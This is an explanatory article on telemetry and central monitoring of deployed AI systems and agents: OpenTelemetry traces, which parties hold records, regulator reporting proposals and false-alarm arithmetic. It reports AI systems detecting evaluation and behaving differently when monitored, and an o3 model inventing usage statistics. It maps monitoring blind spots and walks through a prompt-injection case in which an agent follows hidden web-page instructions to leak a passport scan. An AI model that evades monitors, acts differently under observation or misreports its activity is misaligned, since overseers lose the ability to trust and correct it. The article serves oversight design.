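# Real-time telemetry and central monitoring of deployed AI systems

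## What a deployed AI system records and who holds the records

Telemetry is the stream of records that a running system produces automatically about its own activity and sends elsewhere for analysis. Software companies have long used it to find faults and keep services online. They now also collect it from chatbots and from AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as web browsers and code. Several proposals would send part of this stream outside the company, to a regulator, an auditor or a central facility that receives records from many AI operators.

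AI systems need monitoring in use because testing them beforehand has limits. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Evidence of how a system behaves in real use therefore has to be collected during that use. How much an outside overseer could learn from the records depends on what they contain and who stores them.

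### Logs, metrics and traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common software and naming rules for telemetry. Its introductory guide, *Observability primer*, defines a log as a timestamped message about an event, such as a server receiving a request at 13:26:23. A metric is a quantity that software calculates over a period, such as requests per minute or the share of requests that end in an error. A trace records the path of one request through every service that handled it. It consists of nested spans, each of which covers a single operation and has a name, a start and end time, and attributes. The outermost span covers the whole request, and the spans inside it cover the steps.

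A metric can show that an agent made ten times as many tool calls on Tuesday as on Monday, but it usually cannot show which request caused them. A log can show one of the calls, often without the context in which it happened. For that an investigator needs the trace. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, a description of their own company's monitoring product, add that the contents shift when the system is an AI model. Logs fill up with prompts and safety-filter events where they used to hold error messages, and metrics follow token output and cost as well as processor load. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes.)

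### One request, step by step

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the field names for recording calls to AI models. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a call to the tool `get_weather`, the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model puts this into a sentence. If an agent handled this question, its records would have the same structure as those of an agent that moves money for a bank.

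The application that the user types into starts the agent. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, this step produces an `invoke_agent` span, which records the agent's identifier (`gen_ai.agent.id`), its version (`gen_ai.agent.version`), and a conversation identifier (`gen_ai.conversation.id`) that links the messages of one session.

Next the application sends the question to the company that hosts the model and writes a `chat` span for the call. Only the operation and the provider's name are always required. The other fields include the model that the application requested (`gen_ai.request.model`, say gpt-4), the exact model that answered (`gen_ai.response.model`, say gpt-4-0613), the number of tokens sent and received, the reason the model stopped, and an identifier for the response. The longer list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also includes the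 number of tokens the model used for reasoning. The provider's name can be wrong, because many hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software fills in the field as best it can. The application records all of this, and the host keeps a separate log.

Many hosts also run a safety classifier, a model that scores prompts or outputs for signs of misuse. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines the closest thing to a standard record of the classifier's results, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`. Its examples concern relevance and correctness, but its fields would also work for misuse: the name of the test, a numerical score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation, and the response identifier that links the result to the output. Whoever runs the test chooses the scale, so a score of 1 can mean opposite things at two companies. A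 regulator would need an agreed scale to compare classifier scores across the industry.

The model cannot fetch the weather itself. It returns a request for `get_weather`, and the application typically runs the tool and writes an `execute_tool` span with the tool's name and a call identifier. If the tool belongs to another company, the call may use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for such calls, including the method (`mcp.method.name`) and the session (`mcp.session.id`). The tool's owner can log the calls it receives.

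These two companies' records can be connected only if the call carries a shared identifier. In an example from a documentation proposal for the Model Context Protocol, the message to the weather tool has a separate field, `_meta`, containing a `traceparent` value. This value is a string that identifies the whole trace and the span that made the call. According to the documentation for the Go programming language package *mcp* (pkg.go.dev, 2026), this lets requests that cross from one side to the other be linked into a single trace.

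The application then sends the tool's answer back to the model in a second `chat` call, and the model writes its reply. The finished trace has four spans, plus whatever the classifier added. It doesn't contain the word "Paris" unless someone has changed the settings. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the user's message, the developer's instructions and the model's output, on the grounds that they are sensitive and often large. The arguments and results of tool calls are optional too. With these defaults, a question about the weather and a question about making a nerve agent could leave much the same trace. Application developers who want the text can write it straight into the spans, or store it elsewhere under separate access rules and put only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live services with sensitive or bulky data.

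None of these names is final, so a law that copied them would soon be out of date. OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions as in development and has already renamed the provider field once, from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article on the site of the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

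### Who holds which part

Up to four kinds of organisation are involved in answering the Paris question. The developer built the model and often hosts it, though a cloud company may host it instead. The deployer uses the agent or offers it to users, and the tool provider runs the weather service.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper about tracing agents back to the people who run them, gives a simple model of what a host can see. In this model, the host keeps the input, output, time, session and customer account for each call, for a limited period. It sees only what crosses its interface. In the example, the host would have the question, the model's request for the tool, and the weather as the application passed it on. The host cannot tell from its own log whether the application called the tool or made up the result.

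*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) examines what access a deployer has when it rents a model through a vendor's managed service. The deployer may be able to log inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway, if the contract allows it. It cannot access the model's weights or internal activations or independently observe the servers, and the vendor may update the model while the deployer is using it. The field that identifies which model answered is one of the few places where such an update might show up, but the deployer has to rely on what the vendor reports there.

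A cloud company that hosts an AI system holds the call records and often sells tools for viewing them. *NovaFabric* (2026) compares the offerings of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three have converged on OpenTelemetry's names, and Microsoft's viewer can take in records from agents that run elsewhere, but each service mainly monitors the models on its own platform. Signing the record of each model call or linking the records cryptographically would expose later tampering, but none of the three does either. Amazon can certify the delivery of its log of interface events, but this does not cover the prompts and responses of an agent's run. *NovaFabric* has a reason to stress this gap because it proposes a system to fill it. Still, the gap matters more to an outside overseer than to a company's own engineers, who seldom have a motive to alter the logs they use for debugging.

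The tool provider sees the requests that reach its service and what the service does with them, but it may see none of the conversation that led to those requests.

Records can also be scattered within a single organisation. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that each write their own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing the trace identifier from agent to agent would make this straightforward. Doing the same between companies also requires permission. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work noting that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. As a result, a developer usually does not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports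 it.

### When no record exists, or none leaves the premises

The most obvious gap in the host's records comes from contracts. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, some model providers let enterprise customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs, and delete any retained data on request. The host then has no copy of the conversation or soon deletes it, though the deployer may have kept its own. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such terms, but so do customers with something to hide, and the host would have trouble telling them apart afterwards.

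An "air-gapped" network has no connection to the outside, so an AI system's records may be complete but leave the network only when somebody carries them out. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how to monitor in such an environment at all. Rao and colleagues list the question among the barriers but don't answer it.

When a model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, there is no host to keep a log. If the model runs in the same process as the application, OpenTelemetry labels its span `INTERNAL` instead of `CLIENT`. That span is created on the device and leaves it only if the application's developer has arranged for it to be sent and the device is online. The same is true of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, whatever machine they run on.

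When employees use personal AI accounts for work, the account provider may have a full history of that use and the employer may have none. Participants in the NIST workshops described this as a real difficulty for companies.

All of these cases would look alike to a central overseer, because no data arrives in any of them. An idle system sends nothing, and neither does a busy one with its logging off. To tell them apart, the overseer would need another source, such as mandatory declarations from operators of which systems they run, or the bills for computing power.

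### What overseers want to find out

In NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues try to sort out what people mean by monitoring. They worked at NIST, most of them in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. The report gives the number of outside experts as about 200 and, elsewhere, the total as over 250, although the workshop figures add up to 216. They also read 87 papers, starting from 23 and following the citations. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers by theme.

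This method identifies what practitioners find difficult, but not how often each difficulty occurs or how much harm it does. NIST did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Of the 157 people at the large workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and only about 24 as providers of computing power or model hosting, who hold many of these records. The review covered papers only up to June 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now.

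The sorting produced six categories, each with a question. The signals and holders in the table's last two columns follow from the division of records described above; Rao and colleagues do not assign them. A signal here is a piece of telemetry that helps answer an overseer's question.

| Category | The overseer's question | Signal that would help to answer it | Who holds the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
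| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Scores on samples of output over time; changes in the model that answers | Deployer for the scores; host for the model changes |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Metrics for errors, delays, requests and tokens | Host or cloud company for the model; deployer for the application |
| Human factors | How do people use the system, and do they understand it? | Conversation text, session length, user feedback | Deployer; also the host, if the contract lets it keep text |
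| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing the system? Is an agent evading its controls? | Classifier verdicts, prompts, tool-call arguments, patterns across accounts | Host for verdicts and patterns; deployer for tool calls; tool provider for their effects |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the law and the terms of use? | Agent and model versions, logs of decisions and human approvals, breaches of terms | Mostly the deployer; host for breaches of its own terms |
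| Large-scale impacts | What does wide use do to people and society? | Usage statistics from many operators, together with outside data on harm | Nobody holds all of it |

A company can answer operational questions from its own metrics. Security is harder because a deployer sees one customer's tool calls, while a host sees many customers but not their tools. If an attacker spreads the work over two hosts, neither host sees all of it. A system may also behave differently when it detects monitoring, so a log that shows no problems is weak evidence that the system behaves well. Compliance, the category closest to a regulator's job, accounted for one of the smaller shares of statements in both the workshops and the papers. People who raised it worried more about what to look for than how to look for it.

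Rao and colleagues also found five groups of obstacles that apply to all six categories. The first is the lack of trusted methods. Participants often did not know exactly what to measure or how anyone should respond to an anomaly, and useful measures differ so much between applications that a common platform is difficult to build. Monitoring can itself endanger privacy and security. The second is poor visibility, including the weak exchange of information between companies. The third is the pace of change, as vendors release new features faster than monitoring teams adapt and human reviewers fall behind the volume. The fourth is incentives. Competition rewards speed, few companies gain by reporting an incident, and one participant asked how anybody could trust a company to monitor its own compliance. The fifth is cost, which is most severe for long agent tasks, along with a shortage of qualified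 staff.

A central overseer might ease some of these problems by setting a common format and requiring companies to provide information they have no reason to volunteer. Privacy and staffing problems would probably get worse, because one body would hold sensitive records from many companies and need enough experts to read them.

### Live, central and raw are separate choices

"Real-time central monitoring" sounds like a single proposal. It contains at least three decisions, and each can go either way without the others.

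A live feed reaches the overseer within seconds or minutes, unlike periodic reports or records that a company hands over on request. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" How quickly the overseer needs the data depends on what they are trying to find out. If an agent is breaking into a network, a report the next day is useless. A live feed adds little for detecting a slow decline in quality, which shows up only over weeks or months. Speed also helps only if somebody is ready to act. As Naik and colleagues put it, observation is descriptive, and a record of a forbidden action does not stop the action.

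Another question is where to keep the records. One body can collect them from many operators, or each operator can keep its own and give the overseer access on request. The separate storage that OpenTelemetry recommends would allow a middle option, in which operators send the traces to a central body but keep the text. An investigator with grounds to read a conversation would then use the reference in the trace to request it from the operator.

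The remaining decision is whether to keep raw records or summaries. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an AI assistant for scientific computing that treats the two differently. It always sends the computing facility's dashboard metrics on tokens, the length of tool calls, the number of sessions, and the model in use. It stores the text of prompts and responses and the arguments of tool calls only for users who have opted in, and they can withdraw later. The collecting software removes this content for everyone else. The metrics are still counted per user, so these summaries are not anonymous. Summaries can also be used to answer only the questions their designers anticipated. An investigator with a new question needs the raw text, which exposes far more about people who did nothing wrong.

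A regulator could receive live counts of classifier alarms from every large host without storing any conversations. An auditor could instead visit a company once a year to read its raw logs on site and keep no copies.

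## Proposals for AI models to report live to a regulator

### A transponder in every model

Pamela Jasper has proposed that AI models report their activity much as aircraft do. A transponder sends a plane's identity, altitude and speed to controllers on the ground. Under Jasper's *"In-Flight Transponder" Code*, a one-page proposal on the website of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, each model would have a unique identifier in its interface code. While in use, the model would send messages during the day to a central server about its usage, status and "other vital information, including explainable decisions". Either the company that built the model or a regulator could receive the messages.

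Jasper focuses mainly on high-risk uses such as lending, health care, housing and criminal justice. A regulator could see which models were running in these fields without relying on companies' own assessments, and could compare usage across an industry. It could also confirm that a member of the public had dealt with an AI system. Jasper likens the amount of data to what FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, handles in overseeing share trades.

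The proposal is only an outline, with no message format, no list of events that would make a regulator intervene, and no budget. Jasper's *SquawkSierra*, an abstract for the 2021 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, repeats the idea in two sentences.

The mechanism comes from Jon Hill of New York University, whom Jasper credits. Hill's *A Smarter Model Risk Management Discipline Will Follow from Building Smarter Models*, which the risk managers' association GARP published in February 2020, is about banks. A large bank may have several thousand models for tasks such as pricing assets, and it usually finds out which ones are in use by emailing the staff responsible. Hill proposes that developers add an identifier and a call to a "transponder function" to each model's source code. Every time the model ran, the function would send the identifier and version, the time, and the machine's network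 address. The bank could then work out how often and where each model runs, and whether anyone is still using one that it has retired. Models could also pass their identifiers along with their outputs, so the last model in a chain would have a list of all the others that contributed to its result.

Hill and a collaborator tried this in a simulation with 100 made-up models and 100,000 randomised runs, and built a dashboard to display the results. The simulation could not show whether real developers would cooperate. Hill expects trouble because developers would have to edit every model and would gain nothing from it, since the benefits go to risk managers and auditors. Hill also thinks it highly doubtful that outside vendors would install transponders in their products. Heavily used models could clog the bank's network, so Hill suggests saving the messages locally for a while, though the feed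 would then no longer be live.

All of this happens inside one bank, where a senior executive can order everyone to take part. A regulator would need a law to compel participation, and many of the models it cared about would come from the vendors that Hill expects to refuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could easily strip out the identifier, because they also control the code that runs the model. Air traffic controllers can use radar to detect a plane whose transponder is off. An AI regulator's closest equivalent is a record of who buys computing power, which doesn't show which model is running.

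Hill's three fields would also give a regulator little information about conduct. They could reveal that a lender was still using a model it had promised to withdraw, but not that a model was turning people down because of their names. This is presumably why Jasper adds explanations of decisions. Jasper does not describe how a model would produce an explanation or how a regulator would check that it was true.

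### Access to figures that companies already keep

*OpenAI's Telemetry*, an essay published on 24 July 2025 in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, proposes giving regulators access to some of the measurements that AI companies already make to run their services. Regulators would use "a secure, limited visibility, endpoint", an address where authorised software can request particular data. They would fetch figures when they wanted them, and the company would decide in advance which figures were available. The essay suggests this as a way for companies to meet the monitoring commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

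Guardrail logs are probably the most useful data to report live. They record which content filter a conversation triggered, the type of violation, and how the system responded. If refusals of questions about weapons fell by half the day after a company updated its model, a regulator with access to the counts could ask why the next day. Without that access, it might learn of the problem months later or not at all.

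The author argues that these numbers are valuable because companies, rather than officials, devised them, so they show what a company cares about. A company that tracks the length of conversations may optimise for time spent on its service, particularly if it sells sponsored content. The numbers also take little extra work to obtain, since the company has already collected them. But they lose some of their value once the company knows that a regulator is reading them. It could stop calculating a measure that looks bad, or keep one version for its engineers and another for the regulator.

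The essay describes the endpoint in one parenthetical sentence, with no list of required metrics, reporting schedule or way to verify the numbers. Most of the essay is about an experiment in which the author asked OpenAI's o3 model for the data the company held on the author's use of ChatGPT. The model gave precise statistics, including 24 days of activity in the past month, but the author downloaded the conversation history and counted 29. Most of the other figures didn't match either, and the author concedes that the model probably made up at least some of them. The examples of company metrics in the essay's notes, such as a hallucination rate of 2.1%, also came from a chatbot.

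So the essay is weak evidence of what OpenAI records. But the experiment shows that a regulator cannot get telemetry by asking the model for it, and has to connect to the software that records it. The essay's method of catching the errors would also work at a larger scale. An auditor could recalculate the company's metrics from a sample of raw records and compare the results with the company's figures.

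### Linking use to harm

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) focuses more on connecting data that different organisations hold than on speed. It distinguishes information about where companies build models into products, which comes mostly from model hosts; how people use those products, which comes mostly from application developers; and incidents and wider effects. Each kind of information is hard to interpret alone. For example, fifty complaints about a program that screens job applicants would be alarming after 10,000 uses but much less so after 10 million.

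The proposals are modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-wide data with individual doctors' observations and can then add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. An AI regulator with linked data might find that many employers were screening CVs with the same few systems, so that one system's bias would affect applicants across the economy. It could also find that operators of critical infrastructure had come to depend on AI for a particular task, and have them reduce that dependence before something failed.

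Stein and colleagues list data that governments could begin by requesting, together with the drawbacks. The table gives a selection.

| Data | What a government could learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of use by industry | Whether a critical sector relies heavily on AI, or on a few suppliers | Competitors could see gaps in the market |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Which uses regulators should look at first | Competitors could see gaps in the market |
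| Use of tools such as web browsers | How far AI systems can act on their own | May expose a company's proprietary methods |
| Anonymised chat logs from users who consent | Whether models flatter users, or safeguards fail | Privacy; people who know they are sharing may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | How much misuse there is and how well safeguards work | Companies have a reason to detect less; attackers can learn from the figures |

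Most of this data would arrive as regular statistics, not as a live feed. AI companies could voluntarily supply aggregated data, similar to what the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives from payment companies. However, the most cooperative companies might provide most of the data and give a misleading picture of the rest. Governments could instead require companies to report, as the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the same office require businesses to answer its surveys.

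This is the most developed of the three proposals, though it is still a position paper and calls its own list preliminary. It builds on *Safe beyond sale*, an essay by Stein and Dunlop (2024). The main gap is that an incident report can be matched to usage data only if it identifies the model and the application, and the person reporting may know neither. Even a good match would show only that heavy use and harm occurred together. If users of therapy chatbots were lonelier than other people, the chatbots might have made them lonely, or lonely people might have sought out the chatbots. Stein and colleagues would add surveys and economic data to help separate such explanations. They also accept that reporting at scale would not work for people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, because these operators would be too small and scattered.

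### The arithmetic of a live feed

None of these proposals includes an estimate of the work it would create. A regulator would have the most work if it received the text of every conversation and searched it for dangerous requests. Jasper's messages would be shorter, but a regulator could not find such requests in identifiers and timestamps.

ChatGPT's traffic gives a sense of how much text a regulator might receive. Its users sent 1 billion messages a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion by July 2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. OpenAI's most recent published daily count appears to be just over 3 billion, from August 2025, which Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* relays from CNBC. If a message and its reply take up 4 kilobytes, or about 650 English words, a day's text is 12 terabytes, or an average of 1.1 gigabits per second. A single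 fast fibre connection can carry that, so transmitting the text would be easier than the other parts of live reporting.

Suppose that one exchange in a million is harmful, and that the regulator's detector catches 95% of harmful exchanges but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, not measured. At 3 billion exchanges a day, 3,000 would be harmful, and the detector would catch 2,850 of them. It would also flag about 3 million harmless exchanges, so fewer than 0.1% of its alerts would be real.

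The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The share of alerts that are real does not depend on the number of exchanges, so a small company's alerts would be just as unreliable as a large one's. Catching more of the harmful exchanges would not help much either, since a detector that caught all of them would raise the share only from 0.095% to 0.1%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in a million, a thousandth of the rate assumed here.

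At five minutes per alert, it would take 250,000 hours for people to review one day's alerts, which is the work of more than 31,000 people on eight-hour shifts. New alerts would arrive at a rate of 35 per second. At an assumed $40 an hour, the review would cost $10 million a day. According to Gailmard, Spence and colleagues in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, the US AI Safety Institute's budget for all of 2024 was $10 million.

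In practice, a regulator would put a second screening stage between the detector and the reviewers, perhaps a larger, slower model that rereads each flagged exchange. The table shows the effect if this stage keeps 90% of the true alerts. It also shows the results without a second stage if harm is 100 times as common.

| Case, at 3 billion exchanges a day | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Review hours a day |
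|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2,850 | 3,000,000 | 0.095% | 250,000 |
| Second stage removes 99% of false alarms | 2,565 | 30,000 | 7.9% | 2,700 |
| Second stage removes 80% of false alarms | 2,565 | 600,000 | 0.43% | 50,000 |
| One detector, harm 100 times as common | 285,000 | 3,000,000 | 8.7% | 274,000 |

In the best of these cases, about 340 reviewers could keep up with the alerts, at a cost of roughly $40 million a year, but the system would miss 435 harmful exchanges a day, up from 150. A second stage can remove 99% of the false alarms only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Both stages may well flag a novelist's poisoning scene or a chemistry teacher's question, which would bring the result closer to the 80% row. The last row matters because the regulator decides what counts as harmful. Requests for help with a nerve agent are presumably very rare, and attempts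 at fraud much more common. A broad definition makes each alert more likely to be correct but gives the reviewers even more to read.

These numbers are out of date and probably too low. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when OpenAI reported 3 billion messages a day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each person sends as many messages as before, the daily total is now about 5 billion, and the single detector would create 430,000 hours of work. People may well send more, since OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that users send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

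Chat is also the smaller part of the traffic. Companies build products on these models by calling them directly, and OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that it was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute this way. ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026), a news report in Kannada, reported that Google had reached 32 billion a minute by October, twice the rate given in Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). At four bytes a token, the two companies together would produce about 270 terabytes a day, more than 20 times the estimate for ChatGPT. Much of this is repetition, because agents resend earlier text with each step.

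Exchanges are also a poor unit for counting agents' work. Inside OpenAI, agentic work through its coding tool Codex now accounts for 99.8% of the tokens that models write each week. An agent's break-in could consist of hundreds of steps that each look harmless on their own, so a detector would have to judge the whole run. No reviewer could read a day of an agent's work in five minutes.

### Sending counts, and comparing companies

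Supporters of central reporting can fairly reply that most of this load comes from sending conversations, which a regulator may not need. The endpoint in *OpenAI's Telemetry* would supply metrics, and Stein and colleagues ask mainly for statistics. If 20 companies each sent 50 figures an hour, the regulator would receive 24,000 a day, which one analyst with ordinary software could manage.

Counts work well for things that happen often, such as outages, refusals, or growth in the use of AI by hospitals. They are poor at revealing rare harm because they still include false alarms. In the example above, the company would report about 3 million alerts a day. If the number of harmful exchanges doubled overnight, the total would rise by only 0.1%, which nobody would notice. If instead the company adjusted its detector and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, the total would jump by 300,000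 with no change in harm. A regulator that received only the total would miss the increase in harm and react to the change in the detector.

A better argument for a central body is that it can see patterns that no single company can, such as dependence on a few suppliers or attackers who split their work between hosts. Comparing companies' data could also reduce false alarms. Suppose that 100 million people use the same two chatbots, and that each company's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them in a week. Each company then has 100,000 innocent people on its list. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, only about 100 of those people are on both lists, so an overlap deserves attention. However, the chemistry teacher who asks both chatbots the same question would still be on both lists. The regulator would also need an identifier that follows people from one service to another, an intrusion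 that collecting only simple counts avoids.

Gailmard and colleagues agree that collecting reports centrally can expose patterns of misuse that emerge only through repeated real-world use. They study incident reporting in fields such as medicine and transport, and warn that overly broad requirements can leave the recipient with too much poor data. They would start by making reports compulsory only for severe, narrowly defined events and keeping them voluntary for lesser harms.

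For a live feed, this would mean that companies did the screening and sent the regulator only the serious cases. The regulator would have a manageable workload but would depend on the companies to find the cases. A company that searched hard for misuse would report more cases than one that barely looked, and so would appear more dangerous. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to test the companies' detectors itself, for instance by sending each company the same harmful requests and counting how many were reported.

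## Proposals for tracking AI agents

An AI agent can do damage directly through banks, booking sites or email providers, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does none until a person acts on it. Each of these companies sees only what the agent does on its own service. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines how an overseer could connect an agent's actions to one another and to the people responsible.

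Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They worry that an agent may take many consequential steps before anyone notices. Harm can also build up slowly. If an agent screens CVs, interviews candidates and reviews the people it hired, a bias in its choices may become apparent only after years, or only when somebody compares many employers. Agents can also start other agents to do part of a task, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for detecting this.

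The proposals begin with agents that a deployer runs as a service. The deployer can already see all of such an agent's inputs and outputs, so it could label the agent's actions, check them as they happen and keep records. Most of the data would stay with the deployer and the companies whose tools the agent uses. Regulators would receive findings or ask for particular records.

### Identifiers and agent cards

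An agent identifier is a label that shows other parties they are dealing with an AI agent. When an agent sends a request to buy a plane ticket, for example, the deployer's software would add a short header to the request. The airline's software would read the header and accept the request, refuse it or ask for more information. An image produced by an agent would instead need a watermark, and a determined user may be able to remove it. Deployers could label everything an agent produces or only important actions such as purchases.

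The least intrusive version of the label shows only that an agent was involved. This is enough for a person to know whether they are talking to a machine, or for a government to count how often agents operate in high-risk fields.

The more intrusive version gives each running agent its own identifier and links it to an "agent card". The card could contain the underlying model's test results and past incidents, the agent's tools and permissions, the goal its user set, and the names of the user, the developers and the company supplying the computing power. The longest version of the card in the paper also includes the people the agent has interacted with. If members of the public reported an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

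The deployer would attach the identifier, and the parties to a transaction would see it. Chan and colleagues leave open who would keep the cards. They add that unique identifiers may need cryptographic protection, because a label that any program can copy is weak evidence of where a request came from.

### Checking actions as they happen

In real-time monitoring, software examines each action as the agent takes it. If the action breaks a rule, the deployer can block it or pause the agent, and may tell the authorities. The user could then ask for a person to review the decision. The first check has to be automatic because agents act too quickly for people to keep up.

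The software also has to decide immediately, so this measure works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on using certain tools or sending out sensitive data. It would probably miss the biased hiring agent, because no single rejection would look wrong.

The least intrusive version checks an action against fixed rules and then discards the data. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that deletes abusive messages on arrival without keeping users' chats. Some no-logging contracts that cloud companies offered certain customers already worked this way in 2024.

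A more intrusive monitor would look for unusual behaviour, or for signs that an agent was gaining a lot of influence, such as very large payments or a large number of sub-agents. It could also combine data from many agents. It is unremarkable for one shop's pricing agent to raise prices, but if dozens of agents raise theirs together, they may be colluding. To detect this, the monitor would need to identify the agents and store their earlier prices, so it could no longer discard all the data it collects.

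The deployer would hold most of this data, though a tool provider could also monitor the requests it receives. The monitoring would therefore be live but not central. False alarms would remain a problem, as they would for a regulator, but a deployer can easily resolve some of them by pausing a suspicious payment and asking the user to confirm it, as banks do.

### Keeping logs for later

Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so that investigators can work out the cause of a harm. The lightest logs contain summaries or a sample of actions. At the other extreme, a regulator could require a deployer to record everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. Separate logs could cover the agent's tool use, its written reasoning and changes to its memory.

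Deployers and tool providers would each log their own side of a tool call. The main difficulty is investigating harms that develop slowly. If a company shut down its hiring agent and started a new one with the same instructions and memory, an investigator would need both agents' logs, possibly years later. But the longer companies keep these logs, the more damage a leak or misuse could do.

### One trip through three services

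Suppose Ana, who runs a small company, asks an agent to book an employee a hotel in Lisbon for no more than €600, pay with the company card and email the employee the confirmation. While comparing hotels, the agent opens a web page with hidden instructions to email the employee's passport scan to a stranger, and it follows them. Similar attacks have happened. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details.

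| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Ana's request, the pages the agent read, and its dealings with all three services | What the services do afterwards |
| Booking site | The guest's name, the dates, the room and the price | Ana's spending limit; the emails |
| Payment company | The card, the amount and the recipient of the payment | Ana's request; the emails |
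| Email provider | Both messages, their recipients and the passport scan | That Ana asked for only one message |

The booking and the payment are what Ana wanted. The email provider handles two messages from an account the agent had permission to use. An identifier would show all three companies that an agent was acting, but not that the second email was unauthorised.

Only the deployer can compare the agent's actions with Ana's request. Its monitor might detect the extra recipient and hold the message until Ana approved it. If the monitor missed the recipient, the log would help an investigator trace the email back to the hidden text. If somebody misused the passport six months later, a unique identifier in the email provider's records would lead to the deployer, provided both companies had kept their records that long.

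### Agents without a central host

Ana could also download an open-weight model and run the agent herself. No deployer would then attach an identifier to the agent or watch it, unless Ana chose to do so. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and tool providers could do some of this instead.

A cloud company could look for customers who run agents on a large scale, since doing so takes a lot of computing power, and ask them to prove they have identifiers or monitoring in place. It would first have to tell agents apart from other heavy workloads, a problem that proposals for hardware-level monitoring also face.

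Tool providers could require agents to have identifiers. For example, a bank might accept payment requests only from agents with an identifier from a trusted source. This could work even for an agent running on a laptop, because it would still need the bank to move money. So that people don't have to use a commercial deployer, open-source software could let them add identifiers to their own agents, and an independent body could certify them. Chan and colleagues base this idea on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. The law could also reduce the liability of users who adopt these measures, instead of banning agents without identifiers.

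Neither approach covers the agent on Ana's laptop well. No cloud company is involved, and one agent would use too little computing power to attract attention anyway. The booking site, payment company and email provider still have their own records, but only Ana has a copy of the request that shows the second email was wrong. A service can turn away only the agents it recognises, and a website built for people may not detect that a visitor is a program. If an agent works entirely on local files, no outside company has any record of it.

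Splitting a task between companies causes a different problem. Ana might use one company's agent to choose the hotel, a bank's assistant to pay and a third company's assistant to send the email. All three are hosted, and their deployers might keep perfect logs, but each would have a record of only part of the task. Chan and colleagues point out that each system may seem too minor to justify monitoring, and that a malicious person could exploit this. A shared trace identifier would help only if every company passed it on and agreed to hand over its records.

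This already happens in ordinary business. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Even if the bank paid for full logging, other companies would hold some of the records, which they don't share.

### Privacy and concentrated power

When an agent handles someone's shopping, banking and correspondence, its records cover much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to monitor than people because much of their activity passes through a few deployers. A government or a deployer could abuse this access.

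Extending the measures beyond deployers would add to the danger. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so requiring them to monitor their customers would come close to having them monitor much of society. They might also store the data badly. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved deployers, people would have to use those deployers even if they logged too much or their agents worked poorly in the user's language. A fault at one approved deployer could affect a large share of the economy.

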